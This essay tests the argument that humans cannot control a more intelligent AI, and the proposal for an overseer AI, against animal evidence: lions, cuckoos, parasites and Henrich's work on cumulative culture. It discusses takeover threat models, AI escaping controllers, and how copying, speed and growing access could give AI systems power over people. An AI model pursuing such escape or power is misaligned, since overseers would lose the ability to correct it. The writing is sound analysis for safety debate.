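# Can a less intelligent species control a more intelligent one? The lion comparison and the proposal for a verifiably safe AI to oversee other AI

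## The argument and what would make it true

Many people doubt that humans could regulate artificial intelligence (AI) once it becomes more intelligent than they are. They often argue that lions cannot regulate humans, so humans will not be able to regulate a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Some also conclude that only another superintelligence could govern AI development, provided its builders had first proved it safe and aligned with human values.

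As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. They are not yet superintelligent, but on some tasks they already outperform the people who check their work.

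### The argument in five steps

1. A less capable agent cannot control a more capable one.
2. AI systems will become more capable than humans.
3. So humans will not be able to control those AI systems.
4. Only an agent at least as capable as those systems could control them.
5. So people should build an AI system that they can prove safe and aligned with human values, and have it detect and stop dangerous AI development by others.

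The "overseer AI" is the system in the last step. The lion comparison is evidence only for step 1. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but steps 4 and 5 need additional assumptions.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made parts of this argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He saw no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely, and argued that any controlling mechanism would have to be at least as smart as the system it controls. The remarks he collected include one very close to step 4: "Artificial Intelligence regulation may be impossible to achieve without better AI".

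### What the words mean

Whether step 1 is true depends a good deal on what "more capable" means. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This makes step 1 nearly true by definition. If a system aims to escape its controllers and they reliably stop it, it has failed at its objective, which lowers its intelligence by this measure.

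Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower sense of intelligence: being better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He explicitly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". The narrower sense leaves open whether the more intelligent side wins a conflict, since a prisoner can be better at planning than every guard and still be unable to escape.

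Which abilities count is a separate problem. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), written mainly by Katja Grace, notes that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. The relevant measure is the capability gap, meaning how far one agent exceeds another at the tasks that decide a conflict between them. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power today is a reasonable start: scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war and politics.

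Control is the ability to set limits on what another agent does and to enforce them when it would rather do something else. A bank controls how much a customer can spend on a card because it can decline a payment the customer wants to make. Influence is weaker. A child who begs for a dog may get one, but can't make the parents agree if they refuse. People often confuse control with influence because both change what someone does, but the difference shows when the other side refuses.

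Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and the goals people want it to have. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives an example of misalignment. If you ask an obedient intelligent car to get you to the airport as fast as possible, you may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, because the car did what you literally asked. Misalignment does not require hostility. The same page describes an engineer who bears ants no ill will but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

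Yampolskiy uses another car example to show how control and alignment can differ. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for a request and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger could use a workout. From one case to the next, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. The example doesn't cover what the car does if the passenger, once at the gym, insists on going home, which would settle who has control.

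### Where the comparison comes from

Alan Turing gave an early version of the worry in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used chimpanzees to make the point in a 2015 talk, which AI Impacts excerpts, while answering the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch. They had reasons to, and humans do have such a switch, as Bostrom showed by pretending to choke. Bostrom answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. This argument is more useful than the comparison alone because it proposes that the more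 capable side guards its own weak points, which is a mechanism one can look for.

In 2019 Stuart Russell named this worry the "gorilla problem", the problem of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. As *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance around ten million years ago. Those ancestors made no decision to do so, whereas AI companies choose to build their systems.

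The best-known version of the comparison in this literature uses tigers. Yampolskiy quotes a line from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the Future of Life Institute, of which Tegmark is president, has nearly the same wording on its site: "humans control tigers not because we are stronger, but because we are smarter". The passage concludes that if humans stop being the smartest on the planet, it is *possible* that they will also lose control, which is a milder claim than step 1. The lion version circulates informally with no known author, and whether it is accurate about lions is a separate question.

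The argument's lasting name comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which called it the "second species" argument: humans would lose control to more capable AI as other animals lost it to humans. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most cognitive work.) Ngo thought this short version was too vague and broke it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with what people want; and, as a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo defended only the claim that there is a "significant chance" of all this happening if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

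The five steps above leave out two of Ngo's claims, about autonomy and conflicting goals. This is a gap in the lion argument, because if a superintelligence's aims didn't conflict with human ones, humans would have little to enforce against it, and the question of who could control whom would hardly arise.

Carlsmith finds the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that humans will be able to shape many aspects of the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary". Carlsmith recommends this version as an aid to intuition, but again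 says that the logic isn't tight.

Yampolskiy treats the lion comparison as much more than an aid to intuition. In a University of Louisville interview, *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity*, he said that there is no precedent for less capable agents staying in charge of more capable ones indefinitely. He thinks nobody should develop general superintelligence until somebody proves that a safety mechanism can scale to any level of intelligence.

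### Never, rarely, or not reliably enough

"A less capable agent cannot control a more capable one" can mean that such control never happens, that it rarely happens, or that it is not reliable enough when failure would mean extinction. People who use the argument seldom say which they mean, and refuting each version would take very different evidence.

Some writers clearly mean that control is never possible. The slides for Yampolskiy (2023), in *Future with AI*, quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence devises. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper concludes that no possible design for a superintelligence is controllable. In principle, a single counterexample would refute a claim this sweeping. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, making this point about the related claim that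 friendly AI is impossible. The counterexample would need a real capability gap, with the weaker side enforcing a limit on a stronger side that wanted to do otherwise. It would not count if the weaker side got its way by being appealing.

Yampolskiy's challenge is harder to meet than it looks because it requires control to last "indefinitely". Nobody has seen any agent control another indefinitely, whichever was more intelligent, so we can learn little about intelligence in particular from the lack of a precedent. A fair test needs a fixed period. Ten years of control over a superintelligence would be informative, and so would a failure in the first week.

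Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, comes closer to saying that less intelligent agents rarely control more intelligent ones. Fortune (2025) reported that at a conference in August 2025 he called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. It is debatable whether a baby has control or only influence. A second example would not weaken this version much, because it already allows for exceptions. To refute it, one would have to survey many pairs of agents with a large capability gap and find the weaker one in control in a good share of them. Alternatively, one could show that the exceptions depend on a condition that people can deliberately build into an AI system, in which case their rarity in nature would matter much less.

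The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, make a more careful version of this argument. They think control may be nearly impossible if the intelligence gap is large *and* the system is trying to escape. But they note that humans have a key advantage because they design the system and decide its goals. Their claim therefore depends on both the size of the gap and whether the system tries to escape, which researchers can study separately.

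The last version of the argument is the most modest and the hardest to refute. Control might work nearly every time and still not be good enough. Suppose an arrangement for controlling a superintelligence has a 99% chance of holding in any given year, independently of other years. The chance that it holds for fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. At 99.99% a year, the fifty-year risk falls to about half a percent. The argument therefore depends on the failure rate, and successes alone are weak evidence that the rate is very low. A run of *n* trials without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, on systems as capable as the one in question.

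Someone who holds this version also has to say what failure rate would be acceptable. Yampolskiy argues that where human existence is at stake, anything less than 100% safe AI is insufficient. No experiment could show that an AI meets that standard, so this form of the argument is a demand rather than a prediction. Someone can hold a much less absolute view and still be alarmed. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

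A common mistake is to switch versions partway through the argument. The examples of lions and gorillas support "rarely" at best, but some people use them to conclude that humans can't control AI, which requires "never". Critics make the opposite mistake when they find one weak animal that controls a strong one and treat the danger as disproved. If "rarely" is true, step 3 should be that humans will probably lose control unless they can create the unusual conditions under which weaker agents keep it. If "not reliably enough" is true, step 3 becomes a warning against building a superintelligence before there is good evidence about how often control fails.

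### From "humans cannot" to "an AI should"

Step 4 also has a problem, even if "never" is right. If a less capable agent can never control a more capable one, a controller must be at least as capable as what it controls, but equal capability may not be enough. Two evenly matched chess players, for example, do not control each other. An overseer AI would need a further advantage, such as a head start or more computing power, and somebody would have to give it that advantage. On the "never" reading, humans could not control the overseer AI either, so the proposal would depend entirely on its alignment.

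The word "regulate" is also ambiguous here. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, regulating AI development means that some humans limit what other humans do, and the capability gap between a government and an AI company is much smaller than the gap between a lion and a person. The lion comparison applies only after a superintelligence exists. Someone can therefore accept steps 1 to 3 and still think that ordinary law could stop people from building one.

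Yampolskiy takes a similar position. He argues that a controller must be at least as smart as the system it controls, but he does not recommend an overseer AI, because each controller would need a more capable one above it, without end. People would also need a well-controlled super-superintelligence before they could design a controlled superintelligence. In *Ep 233* of the podcast The Great Simplification, he instead favours narrow AI tools that solve specific complex problems, and discusses what a global agreement to ban superintelligence would require.

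## Check the example: why humans have power over lions

The main evidence for the first step of the lion argument is that humans have power over lions and not the other way round, which is broadly true. Whether we can learn anything about AI from it depends on what that power consists of and where it came from.

### What the power consists of

About 23,000 adult and subadult lions live in Africa, and another 670 or so live in India. They occupy 7.4% of the area where lions used to live, according to the 2023 Red List assessment from the International Union for Conservation of Nature. *Conservation Status of the African Lion*, a page from the United Nations convention on migratory species (CMS), summarises the findings. The lions' range shrank by an estimated 36% between 2002 and 2023. The assessment relied on range because the head counts carry "enormous uncertainty". Africa once had hundreds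 of thousands of lions, according to *Poaching for Lion Body Parts Could Become an Existential Threat*, a statement from the wild cat conservation organisation Panthera.

*Unsustainable anthropogenic mortality threatens the long-term viability of lion populations in Mozambique* (Almeida, Briers-Louw and colleagues, 2025) counts 426 lions killed by people in 326 incidents between 2010 and 2023, in a country with roughly 1,200 to 1,500 lions. Legal trophy hunting accounted for 33% of the incidents, snares and traps meant for other animals for 27%, poaching for body parts for 25% and retaliation for 13%. Many more killings probably went unrecorded. In Niassa Special Reserve, which has most of the country's lions, the paper's population model fitted the observed trend best if rangers had detected only one killing in five. At that detection rate, people would be killing about 16% of the lions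 outside the protected core each year, rather than about 3%.

Some of this power is control in the strict sense, because people can decide how many lions live in a district and lions can't do the same to people. Mozambique's wildlife authority sets quotas for trophy hunters and moves or kills lions that threaten villages. Conservationists returned lions to the Zambezi Delta in 2018 after the local population died out. Across Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, lion numbers rose by about 12% between 1993 and 2014, mostly because of small, fenced, well-funded reserves.

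Humans kill many lions without controlling them, as when a snare set for an antelope catches a lion. Similarly, an engineer who floods an anthill is not controlling the ants. Poachers break the law, so the government cannot fully control what its own citizens do to lions. The decline of lions has not required a common plan or hostility towards them. If the comparison carries over to AI at all, humans could lose out to AI systems that disagree with each other and never set out to beat anyone.

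The behaviour of other animals is further evidence of how dangerous humans are. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, put automated cameras and speakers at 21 waterholes in and around Kruger National Park for six weeks of the dry season. Three seconds after an animal triggered a camera, the speaker played ten seconds of one of five equally loud sounds: lions snarling and growling, people talking calmly in local languages, dogs barking, gunshots, or birds as a harmless control. To avoid counting one visit many times, the team counted a species' responses as a new trial only if it hadn't heard that sound at that waterhole for at least an hour.

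This gave them 4,238 trials. Animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lion sounds, and they abandoned the waterhole in 40% less time. Of the 19 species or groups of species, 18 either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. Elephants sometimes charged and attacked the speaker when it played lion sounds, but they never did this when it played human voices, and left instead. Human voices also frightened animals more than gunshots did, which suggests that animals recognise people as the source of the danger.

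Zanette and colleagues measured how much other savanna animals fear humans and lions. They attribute the animals' greater fear of humans to the much higher rate at which humans kill prey, partly with dogs and guns. The experiment doesn't prove that lions are afraid of people, because the lions in it never ran, whether they heard humans or other lions.

Human control over lions is also incomplete. Lions attacked more than 1,000 people in Tanzania between 1988 and 2009, and killed and ate the victims in more than two-thirds of the attacks, according to *Fear of Darkness, the Full Moon and the Nocturnal Ecology* (Packer, Swanson and colleagues, 2011). Of the 450 attacks analysed, 432 had a single victim. Nearly 60% of the victims were attacked between 6 p.m. and 9:45 p.m., when people are still outside. In the ten days after a full moon, when early evenings are dark, the hourly attack rate was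 two to four times higher than in the ten days before it.

These attacks give lions some influence, since people have good reason to stay indoors after dark, but lions can't use the attacks to enforce limits on people. Human power over lions depends on more than having a human brain, because someone walking home alone in the dark has the same kind of brain as a hunter with a rifle but far less power over a lion.

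### How long big cats ate people

If intelligence alone gave humans their power, our ancestors should have gained it roughly when they became cleverer than big cats. The fossils suggest that they gained it much later, though the fossils are harder to interpret than news reports imply.

*Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, lived in East Africa around two million years ago and had a much larger brain than a leopard. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency*, tried to identify what had eaten two of them. They trained image-recognition models on 1,296 tooth marks from known lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles. The best model identified the right animal about 85% of the time. Their combined models attributed two marks on a lower jaw from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania to a leopard,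 with probabilities of 88% to 100%. For a mark on the other individual's upper jaw, the probability of a leopard was only 44% or 53%, depending on the method, and the team advises caution about that result.

Even the strong case doesn't show whether the leopard killed its victim or found a body. Archaeology's *AI Analyzes Carnivore Tooth Marks on Human Ancestor Fossils* (2025) reports Domínguez-Rodrigo's argument that it was a kill, because leopards eat flesh and would have had little interest in remains that another carnivore had already picked over.

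Being eaten also doesn't prove that a species is weak. If archaeologists of the distant future dug up only the Tanzanian victims, they might conclude that lions dominated people in the 1990s. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* (Daujeard, Geraads and colleagues, 2016) describes a human thigh bone with tooth marks, found in Morocco and about 500,000 years old. That bone, by itself, doesn't show that carnivores dominated humans either. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* cites the argument that our genus was outcompeting other carnivores much earlier, by two million years ago. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues allow that a different human relative may have become a dominant predator while leopards were still eating *Homo habilis*.

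Evidence of people killing lions is more telling, and it appears late. At Gran Dolina in Spain, someone butchered a lion more than 300,000 years ago. *Earliest evidence of Neanderthal multifunctional bone tool production* describes the carcass as fresh and "perhaps even hunted". The first direct evidence of a kill, by Neanderthals, is only about 48,000 years old. Russo, Milks and colleagues (2023), in *First direct evidence of lion hunting*, re-examined the skeleton of an old male cave lion from Siegsdorf in Germany and found a hole in one rib that doesn't match any carnivore's teeth. Its shape and angle fit a wooden spear that entered the left side of the belly, passed through the chest and stopped against the rib, probably while the lion was lying down. A cut mark on a toe bone from another German cave suggests that Neanderthals also used lion skins at least 190,000 years ago.

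Earlier kills may well have left no trace, so lion hunting could have begun before these dates. Still, the first clear lion kill came well over a million years after the first large human brains, and the lions' range collapsed even later. By 2023, lions had lost more than a third of the range they had in 2002. Human brains didn't change in those 21 years, so something else must explain why human power over lions kept growing.

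### Knowledge that builds up

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has the best-developed answer. He attributes human success to cumulative culture, the skills, tools and ways of organising people that each generation learns from the last, improves and passes on. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from innate brainpower. On their account, the roughly 56 billion neurons our ancestors' brains gained over two million years evolved mainly for learning from and teaching other people, rather than for solving problems alone.

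People tend to copy those who seem healthy and successful. Sometimes a copying mistake or a new idea improves a technique, and others copy the improvement. After many generations, the group has a technique that none of its members could have invented and few can explain. Henrich's favourite example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. People in South America developed a long procedure that makes it safe. When traders took the plant to Africa without the procedure, people there ate it improperly processed and slowly poisoned themselves. They were as intelligent as the South Americans, but the harm from poor processing builds up so gradually that an intelligent person can easily miss it.

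A large population helps this process because more people produce more new ideas, and a skill is less likely to die with the last person who knows it. Connections between groups also help, because most inventions combine existing ideas. Henrich and Muthukrishna call such a network of minds a "collective brain" and cite historical and experimental evidence that bigger ones innovate faster.

Henrich applied this to conflicts between human groups in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*). Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, but DNA suggests they lived in much smaller groups. The newcomers may also have had projectile weapons such as bows, although Henrich says nobody knows exactly what gave them the advantage. The Inuit expansion across the Arctic, which wiped out the Dorset people,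 is a more recent case and can be explained without a difference in intelligence. The Inuit had bows, dog sleds, boats and customs that kept distant communities in touch. The Dorset had spread out, lost contact with each other and probably forgotten some of the technology they once had.

On this account, a poacher could not make his rifle himself. He relies on miners, chemists, metalworkers and gunsmiths he has never met, most of them dead. A lion that escapes from a snare may learn to avoid the next one, but as far as anyone knows, lions have no way to build on such lessons over centuries, as people did with the snare. The power that matters comes from a population and its stock of tools, which an individual human can use.

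Individual intelligence still matters, and some of the claims used to downplay it are contested. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, reports that trained chimpanzees often beat people at remembering briefly flashed digits and at a simple strategy game, but reserves judgement on whether the two species have similar raw brainpower. More importantly, learning from others takes intelligence too. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* cites findings that cumulative culture appears only once individuals pass certain thresholds of problem-solving ability. Chimpanzees teach each other a little but have never built up the knowledge to make anything like a rifle. Individual intelligence seems to be necessary for human power over lions, but people also needed a great deal of accumulated knowledge to gain that power.

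### One winner, counted many times

If the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one, that should also be true for pairs of animals that don't include humans. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, tests this on chimpanzees, which share parts of their range with leopards. Chimpanzees don't reshape the environment to keep leopards out, and leopards quite often kill them. The author describes the post as underinformed musings and cites no field studies, so it is more useful for raising the question than for settling it.

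Elephants are another good test. They are probably more intelligent than lions, but lions still kill elephant calves. Adult elephants can defend themselves well, largely because they are big and bunch together, but they do nothing to limit the number of lions. Elephants are also far more intelligent than moths, but they don't control them, because they have neither a reason nor the means to do so. Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice is similar. A gap in intelligence by itself doesn't produce control, at least among animals that don't accumulate technology.

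The long list of animals under human power, including lions, gorillas and whales, is much weaker evidence that more intelligent species control less intelligent ones than it looks, because humans won in every case and for the same reasons. If a very tall boxer beats fifty opponents, we learn a lot about that boxer but not much about whether height wins fights. To learn about height, we would need other tall boxers. As far as we know, only one lineage on Earth has turned intelligence into large-scale control of other species, so the sample size is close to one. The expansions of one human group at another's expense add a few more cases, but they support the importance of tools and organisation.

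*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes a similar objection, that human dominance did not come from individual intelligence alone, so an AI system individually smarter than any human would not necessarily gain the same dominance. The forum post goes further and suggests that humans crossed a qualitative divide that other animals did not. If so, the important question is whether there is another divide above us, which one example can't answer.

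Being cleverer also doesn't help much in some conflicts. One commenter on the post gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, even a much more intelligent opponent does best to swerve. A weaker side can sometimes win like this, but only if it has a threat that the stronger side can't disarm beforehand, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would anticipate such threats.

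### Whether AI systems have the same advantages

The single-data-point objection is right that individual intelligence poorly predicts who controls whom, but it can give false comfort about AI. AI systems could have much more than individual intelligence, and several of their likely advantages are the ones Henrich thinks made humans powerful.

It takes 20 or 30 years to train a human expert, and the expertise dies with the person. A company can copy a trained AI system, with everything it has learned, in minutes. Patel suggested to Henrich that the copies could exchange information much faster than speech allows, and that their number could grow as fast as the supply of computers. He also pointed out that when a company works unusually well, as SpaceX has, nobody knows how to reproduce it, because what makes it work is spread across people who eventually leave. A company made of AI systems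 could be copied a thousand times, with each copy working on a different engineering problem.

AI systems also don't have to build up a culture from nothing, as humans did, because their developers train them on a large share of the written knowledge that gave humans their power. One commenter on the forum post suggests that someone with the code and computing power for a modern language model in 1950, but no internet to train it on, might not have got much out of it.

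Henrich found Patel's picture interesting but worried that a population of nearly identical AI systems might have too little of the variety that leads to innovation. Many innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and wars, pandemics and bad weather have repeatedly forced societies to try new things. His work with Muthukrishna also suggests that in a population too closely connected, everyone may adopt an early solution and stop exploring better ones. For example, electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, then all but vanished for a century after the Model T beat them on price and range. But Henrich conceded that developers could run many different variants of an AI system, which would restore some of the variety. His objection is a reason to expect slower progress from identical copies, but it doesn't rule out AI systems having a stronger collective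 brain than ours.

A different objection is that a species or system either accumulates culture or doesn't. Chimpanzees barely do, while humans do and AI systems would, so AI systems could differ from humans only in speed, and could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. I don't think this is very reassuring, because a large enough difference in speed may by itself give AI systems power over humans. Another commenter imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After a few such days, the sleeper would be overwhelmed by developments. A government that needed a month to respond to what AI systems do in a day would be in much the same position.

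The most important difference at present may be physical. To gain power over lions, humans needed rifles, fences and roads as well as the knowledge of how to make them. AI systems run on chips and electricity that people own, and they can act only through the accounts, machines and organisations that people connect them to. This limits what they can do with any collective advantage in knowledge, but the limit weakens as companies and governments give them more access.

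### What remains of the first step

The lion example can't show that a less capable agent *never* controls a more capable one. If "more capable" means more intelligent as an individual, the example also gives little support to the weaker claim that this rarely happens. Among chimpanzees, leopards, elephants and moths, usually neither species in a pair controls the other.

The example still supports a narrower claim. If one population accumulates knowledge, tools and numbers much faster than another, and their interests conflict, the slower population will probably lose control over its living conditions. The evidence doesn't justify more than "probably", because it consists of a single species and a plausible mechanism. Lions also had no part in designing humans, whereas people design AI, which is another reason not to assume the same outcome.

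On this version, a test score isn't enough to judge whether AI systems are gaining the kind of power that humans have over lions, because it measures only how well one system does a task. We would also need to know how many copies are running, whether they keep and share what they learn, what money and machinery they can use, and whether they would work together against limits that people set. A brilliant system without these advantages, running on an isolated computer, is in some ways more like the villager in the dark than the hunter with the rifle.

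It also weakens step 4, the claim that only an agent at least as capable as the AI systems could control them. If the capability that matters belongs to populations, the controller doesn't have to be a single superior mind. Many people with good institutions and tools, including weaker AI systems, might together be able to enforce a limit on a system more intelligent than any of them. How far that can work depends on how large the gap is and how quickly the other side is growing.

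## Look for exceptions: weaker animals that steer stronger ones

The lion example doesn't rule out exceptions, and people who doubt the argument have proposed many. Babies get their mothers out of bed at night, cats get fed on demand, and small birds wear themselves out feeding a cuckoo chick. A good exception would refute the claim that the weaker side never controls the stronger, and it might also show how the weaker side gets its way and whether people could do the same with AI. But in most of these examples, the weaker side seems to be in control only until the stronger side refuses.

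### Babies and mothers

A newborn can't feed itself or threaten anyone, but it can cry, and crying works because its mother is already disposed to respond. In *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015) studied female mice that had never had pups. These mice usually ignore a pup that has strayed from the nest, although its distress calls would bring a mother running. After the researchers gave them the hormone oxytocin, the mice began retrieving pups sooner than untreated mice did, and their hearing centres came to respond to the same calls much as a mother's do.

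The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why evolution would build such a listener. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964), he worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the relative, both counted in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through common descent. For a mother and her child it is one half.

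Suppose that if a mother nurses her baby for another year, she will have 0.4 fewer future children on average, and the baby will later have one more child of its own. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so a tendency to keep nursing will spread. If the baby would have only 0.6 more children, *rb* is 0.3 and the tendency will die out. The rule describes which tendencies become common over many generations, and it doesn't require mothers to do the calculation.

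An AI system has no genes in common with humans, so *r* is zero and so is *rb*, however much people would benefit from its help. The process that produced maternal care would therefore not produce care for humans in an AI system, though this doesn't prove that an AI system can't care about people. Adoptive parents are an encouraging case. They often care deeply about unrelated children, which shows that a motive to care, once it exists, can extend well beyond the relatives it evolved to help.

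Even a mother and her child share only some of their interests. Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose that more milk would raise a baby's chance of surviving by 6 percentage points but lower its next sibling's chance by 10. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who stop. The baby is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so the sibling's loss of 10 points counts as only 5 against the baby's gain of 6, and selection favours babies who demand more. If the sibling's loss stays at 10 points, mother and baby conflict whenever the baby gains between 5 and 10. If the next child will have a different father, the conflict starts at 2.5 points.

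Trivers also pointed out that a baby is too weak to throw its mother to the ground and nurse whenever it likes, so it has to use psychological tactics, such as acting hungrier or younger than it is. These tactics sometimes work, but the mother still decides when to wean the baby, and she has it vaccinated even if it objects.

Some mothers give up their infants entirely. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's *Mother Nature* (1999) describes how parents in early modern Europe left huge numbers of infants at foundling homes, where most of them died. Poverty and a lack of support drove many of these decisions. The babies cried, but they had no way to make their parents keep them.

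### Borrowing a parent's instincts

Cats seem to use the same response in humans. McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *The cry embedded within the purr*, had owners record ten cats purring, both when the cats wanted food and when they didn't. They then played the purrs at equal volume to 50 people, and even those who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant.

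The food-seeking purrs contained a high note at around 380 hertz, within the usual range of a human baby's cry. When the researchers digitally removed only this note, listeners found the purr less urgent. McComb and colleagues suggest that cats learn to exaggerate the note when they find it works.

The experiment measured how people rated the sounds, not whether they got up and fed the cat. Even if they always did, the cat would influence when it gets fed, but the owner would still decide whether it goes outside, whether it has kittens and, in the end, whether a vet puts it down.

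Cuckoos exploit parents more ruthlessly. The common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's own eggs and young. Reed warblers then feed the lone cuckoo as much as they would feed four chicks of their own. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated why in *Nestling cuckoos exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*.

To test whether the warblers were simply responding to a very large chick, the researchers temporarily replaced the cuckoo with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of about the same size. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo. But when the researchers played a cuckoo's begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the nest whenever the substitute chick begged, the warblers fed it about as much as a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth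 to show its foster parents, but it calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood.

Hosts can evolve to reject cuckoo chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests, leaving them to starve. A cuckoo can exploit its hosts only while they can't tell its chick from their own. Hosts take many generations to get better at this, but a superintelligence could notice within minutes that someone was manipulating it.

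Brown-headed cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, have something closer to control. In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) removed cowbird eggs from prothonotary warblers' nests to mimic rejection by the warblers. The nests were in boxes that other predators couldn't reach. Something wrecked 56% of the nests without the cowbird egg, but only 6% of those that still had it. When the researchers narrowed the entrances to keep cowbirds out, no nests were wrecked. Rejecting the egg would otherwise be best for the warblers, but cowbirds apparently punish them for it.

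This enforcement isn't an exception to the rule, because an adult cowbird weighs about three times as much as the warbler, and nobody has shown that the cowbird is less intelligent.

### Honeyguides, parasites and rats

In Niassa, Mozambique, a small wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. It chatters at a honey hunter and flies from tree to tree until they reach a nest. The hunter smokes out the bees, breaks open the nest and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax, so both do much better than they would alone.

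Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds understand the hunters' special call, a trill followed by a grunt. They walked through the reserve playing either that call or another human or animal sound of similar volume. The special call raised their chance of being led by a honeyguide from about 33% to 66%, and their chance of finding a bees' nest from 16% to 54%.

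The honeyguide changes where people walk by giving them information they want. It has a little bargaining power because it could withhold that information. But people can ignore the bird at any time, and those who buy sugar in a shop have no reason to follow it.

Parasites are harder to dismiss because their hosts often can't refuse. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. In *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald put rats in outdoor pens with different smells in the corners: the rat's own, a neutral smell, rabbit urine and cat urine. Healthy rats avoided the cat corner. Infected rats largely lost this fear, and some preferred the cat's smell, which would help the parasite get into a cat.

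The parasite may make rodents reckless rather than steer them toward a particular predator. Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear*, found that infected mice were less anxious and more exploratory in general, not only around cats.

A fungus that infects carpenter ants steers its host more precisely. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there. The fungus then grows out of its head and drops spores on the ants below. Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* that the fungus had formed networks around the ant's muscle fibres but had not entered its brain.

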